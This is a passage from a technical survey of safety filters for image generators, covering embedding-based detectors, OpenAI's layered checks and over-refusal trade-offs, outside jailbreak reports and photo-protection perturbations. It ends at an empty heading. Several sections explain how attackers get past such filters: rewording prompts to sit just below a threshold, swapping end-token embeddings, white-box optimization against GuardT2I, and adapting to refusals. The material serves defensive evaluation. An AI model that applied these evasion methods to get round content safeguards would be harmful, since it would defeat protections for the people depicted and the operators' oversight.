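Latent Guard did almost as well on the new concepts as on those it had trained on. Plain CLIP embeddings did poorly even though they come from the same encoder, which shows that Latent Guard's added layer matters. The language model did better on adversarial prompts, probably because garbled text is easy to spot, but it took 0.38 seconds per prompt.

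The adversarial test somewhat favors Latent Guard. Its strings imitate the original prompt's embedding in the same encoder that the filter reads, so a string that imitates it successfully also preserves the evidence the filter uses to detect it. The strings were not designed to evade the layer that Latent Guard adds.

Latent Guard correctly classified 79.4 and 70.1 percent of prompts from two other collections, although the team tuned the threshold on each collection. When they removed half of the concepts from the list, accuracy fell to 60.0 and 62.9 percent. The filter can recognize synonyms of a listed concept, but it depends on the list containing something close enough.

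### GuardT2I turns the embedding back into words

Yang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *GuardT2I*, use a language model to translate the embedding back into a sentence, which simpler tools can then check. They added cross-attention to the language model so that the embedding steers what it writes, and trained it on 10 million captions from the web. For each caption, the generator's text encoder supplies the embedding e, and the language model learns to reproduce the caption token by token. Training minimizes

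loss = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, e)

where yₜ is the caption's token number t and p is the probability that the model gives it. A correct token with a probability of 0.99 adds only 0.01 to the loss, while one with a probability of 0.1 adds 2.3. The team deliberately kept sexual and violent captions in the data, because the model can write such words only if it has learned them. Training needs no adversarial prompts and no labels.

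After the model translates a prompt's embedding, GuardT2I checks the translation for any of 25 explicit words. It also uses a separate model to measure how similar the translation is to the original prompt, and flags the prompt if the similarity is too low.

A mismatch is a warning sign because an adversarial prompt must look innocent or meaningless to get past a text filter, while its embedding must carry the forbidden meaning. The translation shows the meaning of the embedding, so it differs from the prompt's words. An ordinary prompt has no such gap, and the model was trained to reproduce ordinary captions. In the published examples, a caption about a white teddy bear in a birthday hat came back unchanged, with a similarity of 1.00. The other harmless examples scored at least 0.90, and the adversarial ones scored between 0.01 and 0.37.

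The similarity check alone detected adversarial prompts almost as well as the similarity check and word list together. Over four collections of these prompts, the word list alone had an average AUROC of 0.597, the similarity check alone 0.946, and the two together 0.956.

But a mismatch can also mean that the language model translated the prompt badly, and Yang and colleagues report that rare technical terms sometimes cause false alarms. GuardT2I can also miss harmful prompts that are openly worded. It passed a prompt for a fake news picture of Donald Trump, presumably because the translation matched the prompt and contained no listed word. The team suggests adding his name to the list, but that would also block harmless pictures of him.

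The team compared GuardT2I with commercial moderation tools. The table shows the share of harmless prompts each tool would flag with its threshold set to catch 95 percent of the harmful ones. People wrote the harmful prompts in I2P, and attack programs produced the rest.

| Harmful prompts | OpenAI | Microsoft Azure | AWS Comprehend | GuardT2I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SneakyPrompt | 4.4% | 61.5% | 19.8% | 6.5% |
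| MMA-Diffusion | 40.2% | 57.6% | 5.0% | 6.6% |
| I2P, sexual | 35.5% | 77.5% | 90.5% | 25.5% |
| I2P, all | 59.1% | 98.3% | 95.6% | 35.0% |
| Ring-A-Bell | 0.7% | 1.1% | 6.3% | 0.4% |
| P4D | 25.4% | 80.0% | 80.4% | 41.7% |
| Average | 27.6% | 62.7% | 49.6% | 19.3% |

GuardT2I had the best average result, but OpenAI's tool did better on SneakyPrompt and P4D, and Amazon's did slightly better on MMA-Diffusion. GuardT2I's average false positive rate of 19.3 percent would also be far too high for a public service, so an operator would have to accept a lower detection rate to reduce it. The filter takes only about 0.06 seconds and can run while the image is being generated, so it doesn't delay harmless requests and can stop harmful ones early.

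### Other teams got weaker results from both filters

*AEIOU* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested both filters on nine collections of prompts. Latent Guard caught 50.2 percent of the harmful prompts and wrongly flagged 14.0 percent of the harmless ones. GuardT2I caught 71.0 percent and wrongly flagged 7.8 percent.

The false positive rate of GuardT2I varied widely between studies, even on similar harmless prompts. On captions from COCO, which Wang and colleagues also used, Maljkovic, Briglia and colleagues reported a rate of 23 percent in *Harnessing Hyperbolic Geometry for Harmful Prompt Detection and Sanitization* (2026), and Qi, Tang and colleagues reported 47.7 percent in *SafeGuider* (2025). The teams probably used different thresholds, so a single published rate is a poor guide to how the filter would perform in a real service.

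GuardT2I's detection rate also varied in tests by Maljkovic and colleagues. It caught 92 percent of the harmful prompts in one collection but only 9 percent in NSFW-56k, which consists of sexually explicit prompts. This may be because an openly worded prompt translates back into the same words. It would then pass the similarity check, and GuardT2I would catch it only if it contained one of the 25 listed words.

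### SafeGuider and other recent detectors

SafeGuider uses a smaller part of the embedding, the list of numbers for the token that marks the end of the text. CLIP's text encoder produces 77 lists of 768 numbers for each prompt, one per token. Each token's list depends only on that token and earlier ones, so the end token's list is the first that can summarize the whole prompt. Qi and colleagues found that the end token's embeddings formed separate clusters for harmless prompts, harmful prompts in natural language and prompts with adversarial symbols. They trained a small neural network on about 80 percent of a set of 9,275 harmless captions and 10,585 harmful prompts to tell the two apart.

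If the network classifies a prompt as unsafe, SafeGuider edits it instead of refusing it. A search removes tokens until the embedding counts as safe but still resembles the original, and the generator makes an image from the remaining tokens. In the team's tests, this step added about 12 seconds per prompt on average, while generating the image took 65 seconds.

The table compares the first step with GuardT2I, using Qi and colleagues' measurements of both on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The network had been trained on other prompts from the META and MMA-Diffusion collections, but not on the remaining three attack collections.

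| Measure | GuardT2I | SafeGuider |
|---|---|---|
| Missed: META, sexual | 26.33% | 2.05% |
| Missed: MMA-Diffusion | 17.70% | 1.12% |
| Missed: I2P, sexual | 25.46% | 5.48% |
| Missed: SneakyPrompt | 6.50% | 2.78% |
| Missed: P4D | 11.01% | 0.46% |
| Harmless COCO captions flagged | 47.66% | 0.15% |

Wang and colleagues look inside the text encoder instead. It consists of layers, each with several attention heads that extract information from the prompt separately. In their view, the final embedding mixes the heads' outputs so thoroughly that a harmful signal from a few heads can get lost among harmless ones. They therefore compute a direction for each head that best separates harmful from harmless prompts:

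u = S⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀)

Here μ₁ and μ₀ are the head's average outputs for harmful and harmless prompts, and S measures how much its outputs vary within each group. Suppose a head's output has two numbers, and the averages differ by 2 in both. If the numbers vary independently, with variance 4 for the first and 1 for the second, then u is (0.5, 2), so the more consistent number gets four times the weight. For a new prompt, AEIOU measures how far each head's output extends along that head's direction and averages the results. It caught 98.3 percent of the harmful prompts with a false positive rate of 0.85 percent, and took less than a millisecond per prompt.

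HyPE, a detector by Maljkovic and colleagues, uses an encoder that places prompt embeddings in hyperbolic space, a curved space that suits hierarchies. It flags every prompt that lies more than a certain distance from the center. HyPE learns only this distance from harmless prompts, and its encoder had already learned from pairs of safe and unsafe examples. HyPE caught 99 percent of the prompts in NSFW-56k but only 66 percent of those from I2P, and it flagged 1 percent of COCO captions.

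These low false positive rates may not hold for real users. COCO captions are plain descriptions of everyday photographs, and Wang and colleagues removed all captions with sensitive words. People who use image generators often write long strings of style terms and artists' names. A detector trained on plain captions and harmful user prompts could partly learn to recognize the style of user prompts rather than the harm in them.

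Two results suggest this. AEIOU flagged at least 96.5 percent of the I2P prompts, although JailbreakDiffBench's annotators judged 36.3 percent of I2P to be safe or unrelated to image safety. If those judgments are right, AEIOU flagged at least nine in ten of these prompts, since it left at most 3.5 percent of I2P unflagged, though some of them may still produce inappropriate pictures. When Maljkovic and colleagues tested HyPE on SneakyPrompt's harmful prompts and similar but safe ones, it flagged 93 percent of the harmful prompts, and 68 percent of all the prompts it flagged were harmful. With equal numbers of both kinds, this implies that it flagged about 44 percent of the safe prompts. The same calculation gives only about 2 percent on two other paired sets.

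FLUX.1 uses two text encoders, CLIP and T5. When Qi and colleagues adapted SafeGuider to it, they could keep their network for CLIP but had to retrain it for T5. SafeGuider then missed at most 6.44 percent in two tests. AEIOU worked about equally well on three types of encoder after being refitted for each one. *Keep It CALM* (2026) compared the same three types and found that removing a general "unsafe" component from embeddings had a similar pattern of effects in all of them, but the effects differed in size. A threshold that works for one encoder may therefore be wrong for another.

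### Approaching the threshold from below

*Disciplined Diffusion* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a weakness in filters that compare a similarity score with a fixed threshold. An attacker can reword a forbidden prompt until its similarity to every listed concept is just below the threshold, while keeping most of its meaning. A filter that blocks everything above 0.80 would stop a prompt that scores 0.82 but pass a rewording that scores 0.79, even if both would produce nearly the same picture. The attacker can tell from each refusal or picture which side of the threshold the last attempt fell on.

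*PurifyGen* (2025) gives another reason to distrust a single similarity score. An embedding has so many dimensions that it can be close to both harmful and harmless concepts, or to neither. A high similarity to a harmful concept is therefore hard to interpret without comparing it to the similarity to a harmless one.

When a filter reads the generator's own embedding, an attacker trying to get below its threshold has to weaken the same content that produces the picture. Yang and colleagues tested this by optimizing 100 prompts with full knowledge of GuardT2I. At the most successful setting, 62 percent of the prompts passed and about 26 percent of those produced explicit pictures, for an overall success rate of 16 percent. With more computing time, about 30 minutes per prompt, the overall rate rose to 24 percent. The true rates may be higher, because they counted explicit pictures using Stable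 Diffusion's own safety checker, which misses many of them.

Qi and colleagues ran a similar test on SafeGuider, and the attack's success rate never exceeded 1.84 percent. HyPE's recall fell from 99 to 12 percent when the attack concentrated on evasion, but Maljkovic and colleagues say the prompts lost most of their harmful meaning. They support this with example prompts and pictures but do not report what share of the pictures was still harmful, so their result is hard to compare with the other two.

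Disciplined Diffusion compares a prompt with groups of prompts instead of single concepts. A small network first adjusts the prompt's CLIP embedding so that harmful and harmless prompts lie further apart. The program then finds the most similar embeddings in two stored collections, one of harmful prompts and one of harmless prompts. A second network turns the two group distances into a safety score. In the example above, the prompt at 0.79 would escape a threshold of 0.80. But if its nearest harmful neighbors averaged a similarity of 0.78 and its nearest harmless ones only 0.55, the comparison would still suggest that the prompt is harmful. Espresso applies the same idea to finished pictures by pairing each forbidden concept with an acceptable one.

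The system also avoids refusals. If the safety score is too low, it still makes the picture but checks it before showing it. It adds noise to one patch of the picture's latent at a time, decodes the result, and measures how much the similarity to the harmful prompts falls. A large fall means the patch contained harmful content. The system blurs those patches and shows the user the result.

Zhang and colleagues counted exposed body parts with NudeNet, a nudity detector. Their system reduced the count by 96.7 to 99.7 percent compared with unprotected Stable Diffusion on four collections of sexual prompts. Stable Diffusion's safety checker reduced it by 71 to 75 percent. The strongest rival, SafeGen, which alters the image network itself, reduced it by 92.7 to 99.4 percent.

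These results cover only sexual content, and the comparison does not include Latent Guard or GuardT2I. The prompts came from published collections, so nobody had tuned them against this system. The safety score still has a threshold, though it is presumably harder to approach because an attacker's prompt must resemble a group of harmless prompts as well as avoid resembling the harmful ones. A user who sees a blurred area can infer that the filter reacted. The system must also generate the whole image before it can blur anything, so it does not save the computation that an early check would.

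### Two requests with the same embedding get the same verdict

Even an embedding detector may not check everything the image network uses. SafeGuider's detector checks only the end token's embedding, while cross-attention uses all 77 token positions. Qi and colleagues showed that replacing that embedding with one from a harmless prompt makes the detector pass a harmful request. No typed prompt can produce that combination, so the attack works only on services that accept embeddings directly instead of text.

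The filters described here have a larger blind spot, which reading all 77 positions would not fix. They judge a prompt by its embedding alone, but the picture also depends on the latent and the weights. Two requests with the same embedding must therefore get the same verdict, however different the pictures turn out. Latent Guard, for example, compares a concept's embedding with the prompt's, and both come only from text.

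If a user uploads a picture and asks an editing service to "make the colors warmer", the prompt has the same embedding whether the picture is a holiday photo or one prepared to carry forbidden content. GuardT2I would translate that embedding back into much the same words and find neither a mismatch nor a forbidden term. An operator could lower the threshold until the filter blocked the request, but the filter would then block the same instruction for every user. The same problem arises when the prompt is harmless but generation starts from a stored latent with a planted logo.

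Backdoors are a partial exception. If an attacker has altered the image network and uses an ordinary word as the trigger, the prompt's embedding also looks ordinary, so the filter can't detect the attack. But if the attacker has altered the text encoder so that the trigger produces the embedding of something forbidden, a filter that reads this embedding could detect the change. GuardT2I might reveal a mismatch between the harmless prompt and its translation, whereas a separate text filter would check only the harmless words.

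## OpenAI's image safety system in 2025 and 2026

A company that runs the whole service can check uploaded pictures and finished images as well as prompts. OpenAI does this in ChatGPT and publishes test results in documents called system cards. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), people create 4 billion images a week with its tools. At that volume, a filter that wrongly refused 0.1 percent of requests would block about 4 million a week.

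The cards cover the image generator in GPT-4o (March 2025), ChatGPT Images 2.0 (April 2026) and ChatGPT Images 2.5 (September 2026). OpenAI released Images 2.6 on November 4, 2026, and lists a separate card for it on its *Deployment safety* site, so the results for 2.5 may not hold for the newest version.

GPT-4o's image generator is the only one of these that OpenAI identifies as autoregressive rather than a diffusion model. Its cards for 2.0 and 2.5 don't give the architecture, but checks on inputs and outputs work with either type.

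### The checks in the order a request meets them

When a user asks ChatGPT for an image, language models first judge whether the request breaks OpenAI's policy, and ChatGPT refuses if it does. OpenAI calls these "LLM-based policy checks" in the card for 2.5, while the card for 2.0 mentions only classifiers. In the 2025 system, the chat model was the first filter, since it could decline to start the image tool.

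If the request passes, a second model checks it. This monitor is a reasoning model, which works through a problem in steps before it answers. OpenAI trained it to apply its content policies to text and pictures, and it checks the wording and the uploaded photo. For 2.5, OpenAI also lists a combined analysis of the two, since an edit can be malicious even when neither the photo nor the wording is objectionable alone.

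After the generator produces an image, the monitor runs a final check, and the user sees the image only if the monitor finds no violation. The monitor appears to be a different model from OpenAI's public moderation API, so the API's low recall in JailbreakDiffBench is not evidence about ChatGPT.

In 2025, OpenAI had separate checks for child safety. It compared every uploaded picture with known child abuse images, and it used a classifier to recognize photos of children because it did not let users edit them. In a test on close to 4,000 pictures, the classifier recognized 97 percent of the photorealistic children, but one in five of the pictures it labeled as children was something else. It recognized only 77.6 percent of the adults as adults. OpenAI had tuned it to treat doubtful cases as children, so some adults presumably could not edit pictures of themselves.

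Biological weapons are another special case. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) reports that an expert found some generated pictures, such as infographics, accurate enough that they might help a novice make dangerous substances. OpenAI therefore gave the monitor a biological policy written for images. It tested the monitor under this policy on 772 pictures and said it did about as well as the company's similar systems for text, but published no rates. OpenAI also reviews conversations afterwards for signs of biological misuse and suspends some accounts that keep trying.

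### The cost of extra refusals in 2025

Each additional check can also stop requests that the policy allows. OpenAI measured this for GPT-4o's image generator by running the same tests with and without the chat model's refusals, keeping the prompt and output checks on in both cases.

The tests used three kinds of material. The first came from outside testers (red teamers) who had tried to get past the safeguards. OpenAI turned thousands of their conversations into a test that it could replay automatically. The second was a set of thousands of synthetic conversations that OpenAI generated, some with uploaded pictures. The third was a set of text prompts meant to reflect real use. In the table, the safe share is the share of cases in which the system produced nothing that broke the policy.

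| Test material | Chat model refusals | Safe share | Share of permitted requests served |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red teamers' conversations | Off | 0.955 | 0.941 |
| Red teamers' conversations | On | 0.971 | 0.856 |
| Synthetic conversations | Off | 0.969 | 0.899 |
| Synthetic conversations | On | 0.975 | 0.830 |
| Realistic prompts | Off | 0.929 | 0.996 |
| Realistic prompts | On | 0.932 | 0.993 |

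In the red teamers' conversations, the refusals prevented 16 unsafe results per 1,000 but also blocked an additional 85 of every 1,000 permitted requests. Both effects were larger for violent, abusive and hateful images, where the share of safe results rose from 91.4% to 95.2% and the share of permitted requests served fell from 91.7% to 79.5%. OpenAI generally allows violence in art and fiction, and says the line between graphic violence and creative or documentary uses is hard to draw.

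On realistic prompts the refusals made hardly any difference, with 3 fewer unsafe results and 3 more wrong refusals per 1,000. The likely reason is that permitted requests in a red-team test lie close to the limits of the policy, and most everyday requests don't. (The safe share of 0.929 does not mean that 7 percent of everyday requests end badly, because OpenAI took these prompts from its safety categories.)

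An operator could therefore add the chat model's refusals with little effect on ordinary users, but people who work on sensitive subjects would notice them. OpenAI was trying to refuse less on those subjects at the time. In *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, written in the week of the launch, OpenAI's head of model behavior described a shift from blanket refusals to a more precise focus on preventing real-world harm. The company had tried to block every picture of a public figure with DALL·E, but with GPT-4o it allowed pictures of adult public figures, subject to its other rules, and let those who objected opt out.

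These policy changes also affect the safety figures, because a portrait that broke the old rules may count as safe under the new ones.

### What each layer caught in Images 2.0

For Images 2.0, OpenAI published separate results for the prompt check and the image check. It wrote 3,112 prompts designed to produce images that break its policy, and had the generator make the images even when a filter would have intervened. An automated grader judged each image ten times, and OpenAI used the consensus to decide whether the image broke the policy. It then worked out which violating images each check would have caught.

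OpenAI did this for two modes. In the ordinary "instant" mode, the generator makes the picture directly. In thinking mode, a reasoning model plans the picture first and can search the web. Thinking mode produced so few violating images that OpenAI ran the prompts more than once to collect enough of them.

| Measure | Instant mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
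| Images that broke the policy | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Share of these that the image check caught | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| Share that the prompt check caught | 77.2% | 47.8% |
| Share that at least one check caught | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| Violating images that both checks missed | 27 | 58 |
| The same, as a share of all images | 0.9% | 0.8% |

The image check was stronger than the prompt check in both modes, which fits the pattern in JailbreakDiffBench. But in instant mode, the prompt check caught 60 of the 87 violating images that the image check missed.

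If the two checks made independent errors, about 20 images would have gotten past both in instant mode (0.127 × 0.228 × 685). The actual number was 27, so their errors overlapped slightly more than chance would produce. In thinking mode, independent errors would have given 56 misses, and the actual number was 58. The errors of the four filters in T2I-RiskyPrompt overlapped far more, perhaps because three of the filters were weak on the same categories.

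OpenAI reports that 99.1 percent of the outputs in instant mode were safe, but 78 percent of the images were harmless without any filtering. The filters reduced the share of violating images from 22 percent to 0.9 percent.

In thinking mode, the filters caught a smaller share of the violating images, but users would still have seen slightly fewer violating images per image generated. OpenAI explains that it trained the thinking model to turn a forbidden request into a safe one and draw that instead. The remaining violating images are probably less obvious cases, which are harder for a filter to detect. A system can therefore have a lower detection rate and be equally safe.

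Turning unsafe requests into safe ones could also ease the 2025 trade-off, because the user gets a picture instead of a refusal. But OpenAI did not test Images 2.0 on permitted requests, so it is unclear whether the trade-off has eased. A thinking model that is too cautious might alter pictures that users were allowed to request.

The grader is another source of uncertainty. It is presumably a reasoning model like the monitor, so both may miss the same harmful images, which would then count as safe. Ten judgments by the same model reduce random errors but not errors it makes every time.

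### Results for Images 2.5

For the card of September 8, 2026, OpenAI tested two versions of Images 2.5, Sunburst and Flare, against Images 2.0 on the same set of adversarial prompts. The system showed an unsafe image for 1.09 percent of the prompts with Sunburst, 1.41 percent with Flare and 1.64 percent with Images 2.0.

The figure for Images 2.0 is nearly twice the 0.9 percent that OpenAI reported in April for instant mode. OpenAI does not explain the difference, though the prompts may have been harder or the labels stricter. Without an explanation, comparisons between cards are unreliable. Comparisons between 2025 and 2026 are especially doubtful because OpenAI also changed its evaluation method. It used to check mainly whether an output matched a category of forbidden content, and now tries to judge the risk of real harm.

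The results also allow a rough measure of how much the filters stop. Each prompt ended in a safe image, a block or an unsafe image that the user would see. Leaving out the safe images gives

blocked share = blocked / (blocked + unsafe shown)

For Sunburst this is 21.9 / (21.9 + 1.09), or about 95 percent. The table gives the same calculation for each category.

| Category | Safe image | Blocked | Unsafe image shown | Blocked share |
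|---|---|---|---|---|
| All prompts | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% | 95% |
| Sexual | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% | 99% |
| Hate | 87.7% | 11.9% | 0.36% | 97% |
| Violence and gore | 83.1% | 16.3% | 0.64% | 96% |
| Extremism | 84.6% | 15.4% | 0.00% | 100% |
| Self-harm | 76.6% | 22.3% | 1.13% | 95% |
| Political | 90.4% | 9.2% | 0.35% | 96% |
| Abuse | 72.9% | 25.4% | 1.69% | 94% |
| Wrongdoing, violent or not | 86.9% | 10.2% | 2.86% | 78% |
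| Other | 74.5% | 23.9% | 1.64% | 94% |

The blocked share helps identify weak categories. Wrongdoing stands out because more than one in five of the prompts that did not end in a safe image got past the checks. The checks do worse on wrongdoing than on nudity, possibly because a picture that explains how to commit a theft can look much like any other diagram.

The ratio differs from recall because "blocked" includes prompts that the system stopped before generating an image, and some of those might have produced harmless images. If half of them would have, the filters caught 10.95 of 12.04 percentage points, or about 91 percent.

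The blocked share is also a poor way to rank systems. It is 93.2 percent for Flare and 93.4 percent for Images 2.0, although Flare showed fewer unsafe images. Like thinking mode, Flare generated safe images more often, so the filters had less to block.

The small number of test prompts adds to the uncertainty. OpenAI doesn't give the number in each category, but the percentages fit 193 prompts for sexual content, 245 for wrongdoing and 39 for extremism. If those counts are right, the system blocked 25 wrongdoing prompts with Sunburst and let through 7, and the true blocked share could plausibly be between about 61 and 89 percent. None of the 39 extremism prompts led to an unsafe image, but a true rate of up to about 7 percent could also produce that result.

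None of the differences in unsafe images between the 2.5 models and Images 2.0 is statistically significant. OpenAI used McNemar's test, which counts only the prompts on which two systems had different outcomes. For sexual content, the percentages imply four unsafe images with Images 2.0 and one with Sunburst. In the case most favorable to Sunburst, its one failure was on a prompt where Images 2.0 also failed, which leaves three prompts on which only Images 2.0 failed. If neither system were better, a result that one-sided would occur by chance a quarter of the time (2 × 0.5³). The overall fall in unsafe images from 1.64 to 1.09 percent may be a real improvement, but this test can't establish it. The increase in safe images, from 75.2 to 77.0 percent, is significant, though OpenAI did not adjust for multiple comparisons.

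OpenAI acknowledges that the automated labels may contain errors, that the results apply only to a fixed set of adversarial prompts and to the models and safeguards it tested, and that the prompts do not reflect how often people make such requests.

The card also omits some results that earlier cards included. It has no separate figures for the prompt and image checks, which OpenAI published for 2.0. It also gives no false positive rate, whereas the 2025 card at least reported a substitute, the share of permitted requests served. Without a false positive rate, an outsider cannot tell whether Sunburst's filters are accurate or merely strict. OpenAI (2026) has since published a separate model card for one component, a classifier for images of child sexual abuse. That card covers the classifier's precision in live use, meaning the share of flagged images that are violations.

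### Tests by outsiders

Outside researchers have reported worse results. In June 2026, the BBC reported that Mindgard, a British AI security company, had used simple prompts to get sexual and graphically violent images from ChatGPT. OpenAI responded that it had "introduced additional safeguards against this type of prompt", according to The News International's *ChatGPT safety concerns grow over sexual, violent images created with simple prompts* (2026).

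Mindgard had earlier found that ChatGPT could produce nude deepfakes of real people. According to Capital FM's *ChatGPT can be made to generate sexualised and violent images, researchers find*, OpenAI said it had fixed that problem, but the researchers told the BBC that an alternative approach still worked. Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026) reported in July that the attack also worked on Grok, a rival chatbot.

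In October 2026, Ars Technica reported that researchers at White Circle could fairly consistently get nude images from recent OpenAI and Google models. gen-ai.news' summary of the article, *OpenAI, Google pushing new AI models easily tricked into making nudes* (2026), notes that both companies have publicly committed to preventing sexual images of people made without their consent.

Both findings are consistent with the system cards. Images 2.0 came out in April, so it was probably the generator behind ChatGPT when Mindgard ran its tests. OpenAI's evaluation in September found that this version produced an unsafe image for about 2 percent of sexual prompts, so someone looking for prompts that produce unsafe images should expect to find some.

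### Why a fixed test and an adapting adversary give different answers

A fixed test measures an average over prompts written in advance, but an attacker needs only one prompt that works. Sunburst's 1.09 percent could mean that every adversarial prompt has about a 1 percent chance of success on each try, in which case 100 tries would give a 67 percent chance of at least one unsafe image (1 − 0.9891¹⁰⁰).

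The same average could also mean that 11 prompts in 1,000 work every time and the rest never do. An attacker who tried 100 of the prompts at random would have about the same chance of finding one that works, but could then reuse it without limit and share it with others. OpenAI's published figures don't distinguish between these two situations. Its repeated runs of the same prompts in thinking mode could help to separate them, but it published only the pooled result, not the number of prompts that produced an unsafe image at least once.

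Attackers also use each refusal or picture to choose their next prompt, concentrating on wordings that come close to succeeding. The two checks in Images 2.0 may therefore miss the same prompts more often under attack than they did on OpenAI's test.

The replay method that OpenAI used in 2025 does not test whether an attacker can adapt to refusals. The red teamers in the original conversations could respond to each refusal by trying something else, but in a replay their messages stay the same whatever the new system answers. A safeguard that blocks the recorded wording is scored as fully successful, even if the same person could soon have found another wording that worked.

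Repairs widen the gap between a filter's test results and its performance against new attacks. When a company learns of a successful prompt, it can train its filters on that prompt and similar ones, which improves their results on any test that contains those prompts. The attacker then tries something else, as Mindgard did after OpenAI reported its fix for deepfakes. A test that stays the same also becomes easier over time if developers use its results to decide what to improve. OpenAI says that it trains its monitor on the feedback it collects, but it does not say whether it keeps the test prompts separate from that work.

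When an attacker adapts until something works, news reports rarely include the number of failed attempts, so readers can't tell whether a casual user would succeed or whether one version is safer than the last. A fixed test is better for comparing the safety of versions because every version gets the same prompts. Real attackers may also have fewer tries than researchers if the company suspends their accounts.

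The results of a fixed test also depend on who writes it. In *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever to Create Fake Election Images*, Ahmed and Doyle (2026) reran the disinformation tests they had used in the spring on six image generators and found real safety improvements at only one company. The Brennan Center for Justice, an American law and policy institute, published their analysis and chose the tests with elections in mind. A company tests whether an image breaks its own rules, which may permit a picture that an election researcher would call disinformation.

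A test of adaptive attacks would give skilled attackers a fixed number of tries, let them see every response, and report how many of their goals they reached. Repeating the same test on each new version would show whether attacks were becoming harder. OpenAI already employs outside red teamers, but in its 2025 card it published results only for the recorded conversations.

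## Image editing moves the attack from the prompt to the picture

Latent Guard and GuardT2I read only text, so they cannot judge an uploaded picture together with the prompt, as OpenAI's newer system does. This matters most for editing models, which take a picture and a short instruction, such as "make the background a beach". The picture supplies the face, the clothes and the scene, so the instruction can contain very little. *DeContext as Defense* (Shen, Cui and Yang, 2025) shows Flux-Kontext, an open editor, turning an ordinary portrait into violent, sexual and misleading pictures.

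Changes to the picture that are too small for a person to notice can also alter what the editor does with the same prompt. Much of the research on such changes is defensive and aims to let people alter their own photographs before posting them, so that editing models can't use them. It also shows how much an input picture can control the edit, and why a filter might not detect the changes.

### How an editor reads a picture

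Flux-Kontext encodes the source photograph as a latent and divides the latent into tokens, each representing a small piece of the picture. It then joins three groups of tokens into one sequence: the words of the instruction, the pieces of the new picture it is forming, and the pieces of the source. It applies the attention formula given earlier for cross-attention to the whole sequence, so each piece of the new picture can draw on the words, the rest of the new picture and the source.

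Suppose a piece of the new picture has an attention score of 1 with a word, 1 with another piece of the new picture and 2 with a piece of the source photograph, and ignore all other tokens. Softmax turns these scores into weights of 0.21, 0.21 and 0.58. If a change to the source photograph lowers the last score to 0, the weights become 0.42, 0.42 and 0.16. The photograph then contributes much less to the new picture, even though the instruction is the same.

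Tiny changes can have this effect because a photograph contains many numbers. As a rough model, suppose the score is a weighted sum of 10,000 pixel values, each with a weight of 0.02 or −0.02. Someone who knows the weights can move each value by 0.01 in the direction that lowers the score, which reduces it by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 2. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move the score by about 0.02 (√10,000 × 0.01 × 0.02). A real network is more complicated than a weighted sum, but a program with access to its weights can calculate how each pixel affects the result, make a small change, and repeat.

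### Cutting the connection to the source

Shen and colleagues first tried the standard way of protecting a photograph, which is to change its pixels so that the model's predictions during denoising are as wrong as possible. On Flux-Kontext this produced some blur and odd lighting, but the person remained recognizable. They then removed the model's attention from the new picture to the source photograph. The output followed only the text, which suggested that this attention was the right target.

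A person who posts a photograph can't switch off attention inside someone else's software. DeContext, the team's method, therefore looks for pixel changes that have a similar effect. It measures the share of attention that goes to the source:

r = average of Σₖ A(q, k)

Here A(q, k) is the attention weight that a piece q of the new picture gives to a piece k of the source. The sum covers all pieces of the source, and the average covers all pieces of the new picture and the parts of the network that the method targets. In the example above, r falls from 0.58 to 0.16. DeContext adjusts the pixels 800 times to lower r, keeping the total change to each value within a fixed limit. Each adjustment uses one of 60 sample instructions and fresh random noise, so the protection does not depend on a particular request.

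The source photograph influences the output most in the first denoising steps and in the early and middle blocks of the network, so DeContext concentrates on those. The table shows how closely the face in the output matched the one in the photograph, as measured by a face-recognition network. Lower scores mean better protection. VGGFace2 and CelebA-HQ are public collections of face pictures.

| Photographs and instruction | Unprotected | Standard method | DeContext |
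|---|---|---|---|
| VGGFace2, "a photo of this person" | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.16 |
| VGGFace2, "a dslr portrait of this person" | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.23 |
| CelebA-HQ, "a photo of this person" | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.12 |
| CelebA-HQ, "a dslr portrait of this person" | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.20 |

The protected photographs still led to realistic portraits, but the portraits showed somebody else. Halving the limit on pixel changes raised the score in the first row from 0.16 to 0.40, so weaker changes gave much less protection.

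DeContext also worked on four other instructions, though not equally well. The score fell from 0.60 to 0.14 for adding glasses, but only from 0.72 to 0.36 for having the person look in a mirror. The glasses instruction was one of the 60 that the method was tuned on, and none of the 60 resembles the mirror instruction. Protection may therefore be weaker against requests unlike those 60.

DeContext also fails when the instruction asks for a completely different scene, such as a mountain hike. The editor already gives the photograph little attention in that case, so lowering it further changes little. DeContext gave similar results on a second open editor, Step1X-Edit, but Shen and colleagues leave to future work the task of improving protection against editors whose internals are unknown. There is no evidence yet that DeContext would protect a photograph from a closed commercial service.

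### Disturbing the outlines

Some image editors use inpainting, which keeps one part of a photograph and redraws the rest. A malicious user can keep a person's face and have the model generate a compromising scene around it. *Structure Disruption* (He, Tian and colleagues, May 2025) protects the part such a user would want to keep, because redrawing the rest removes any protection it contains.

Their method acts on self-attention, in which the queries, keys and values all come from the picture and none from the prompt. Self-attention helps the model keep outlines and textures consistent, and the outlines form early. The method looks for a small change δ to the photograph that maximizes

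Σ |Q(photograph + δ) − Q(photograph)|

where Q stands for the self-attention queries at the first denoising step, and the sum runs over the layers of the network. Once the model has lost the outlines, the damage spreads. In one example, the model also stopped linking the word "dog" to the right part of the picture, although nobody had touched the text.

The team measured success with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which is higher when two sets of pictures differ more. They compared edits of protected photographs with edits of the originals. On faces, the method reached an FID of 265, compared with 155 for random noise and 233 for the best earlier method. It took about a minute and a half per picture. The team optimized the changes for Stable Diffusion 2, but the changes also worked on version 1.5, with an FID of 222 compared with 142 for random noise.

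A real user will rarely select exactly the area the protector expected. When the team varied the outline of the selected area on pictures of animals and objects, the FID fell from 179 to 127, still well above the 66 for random noise. The method has only been shown to work on inpainting, and He and colleagues note that many newer editors don't need a selected area.

### Sending the edit to the wrong place

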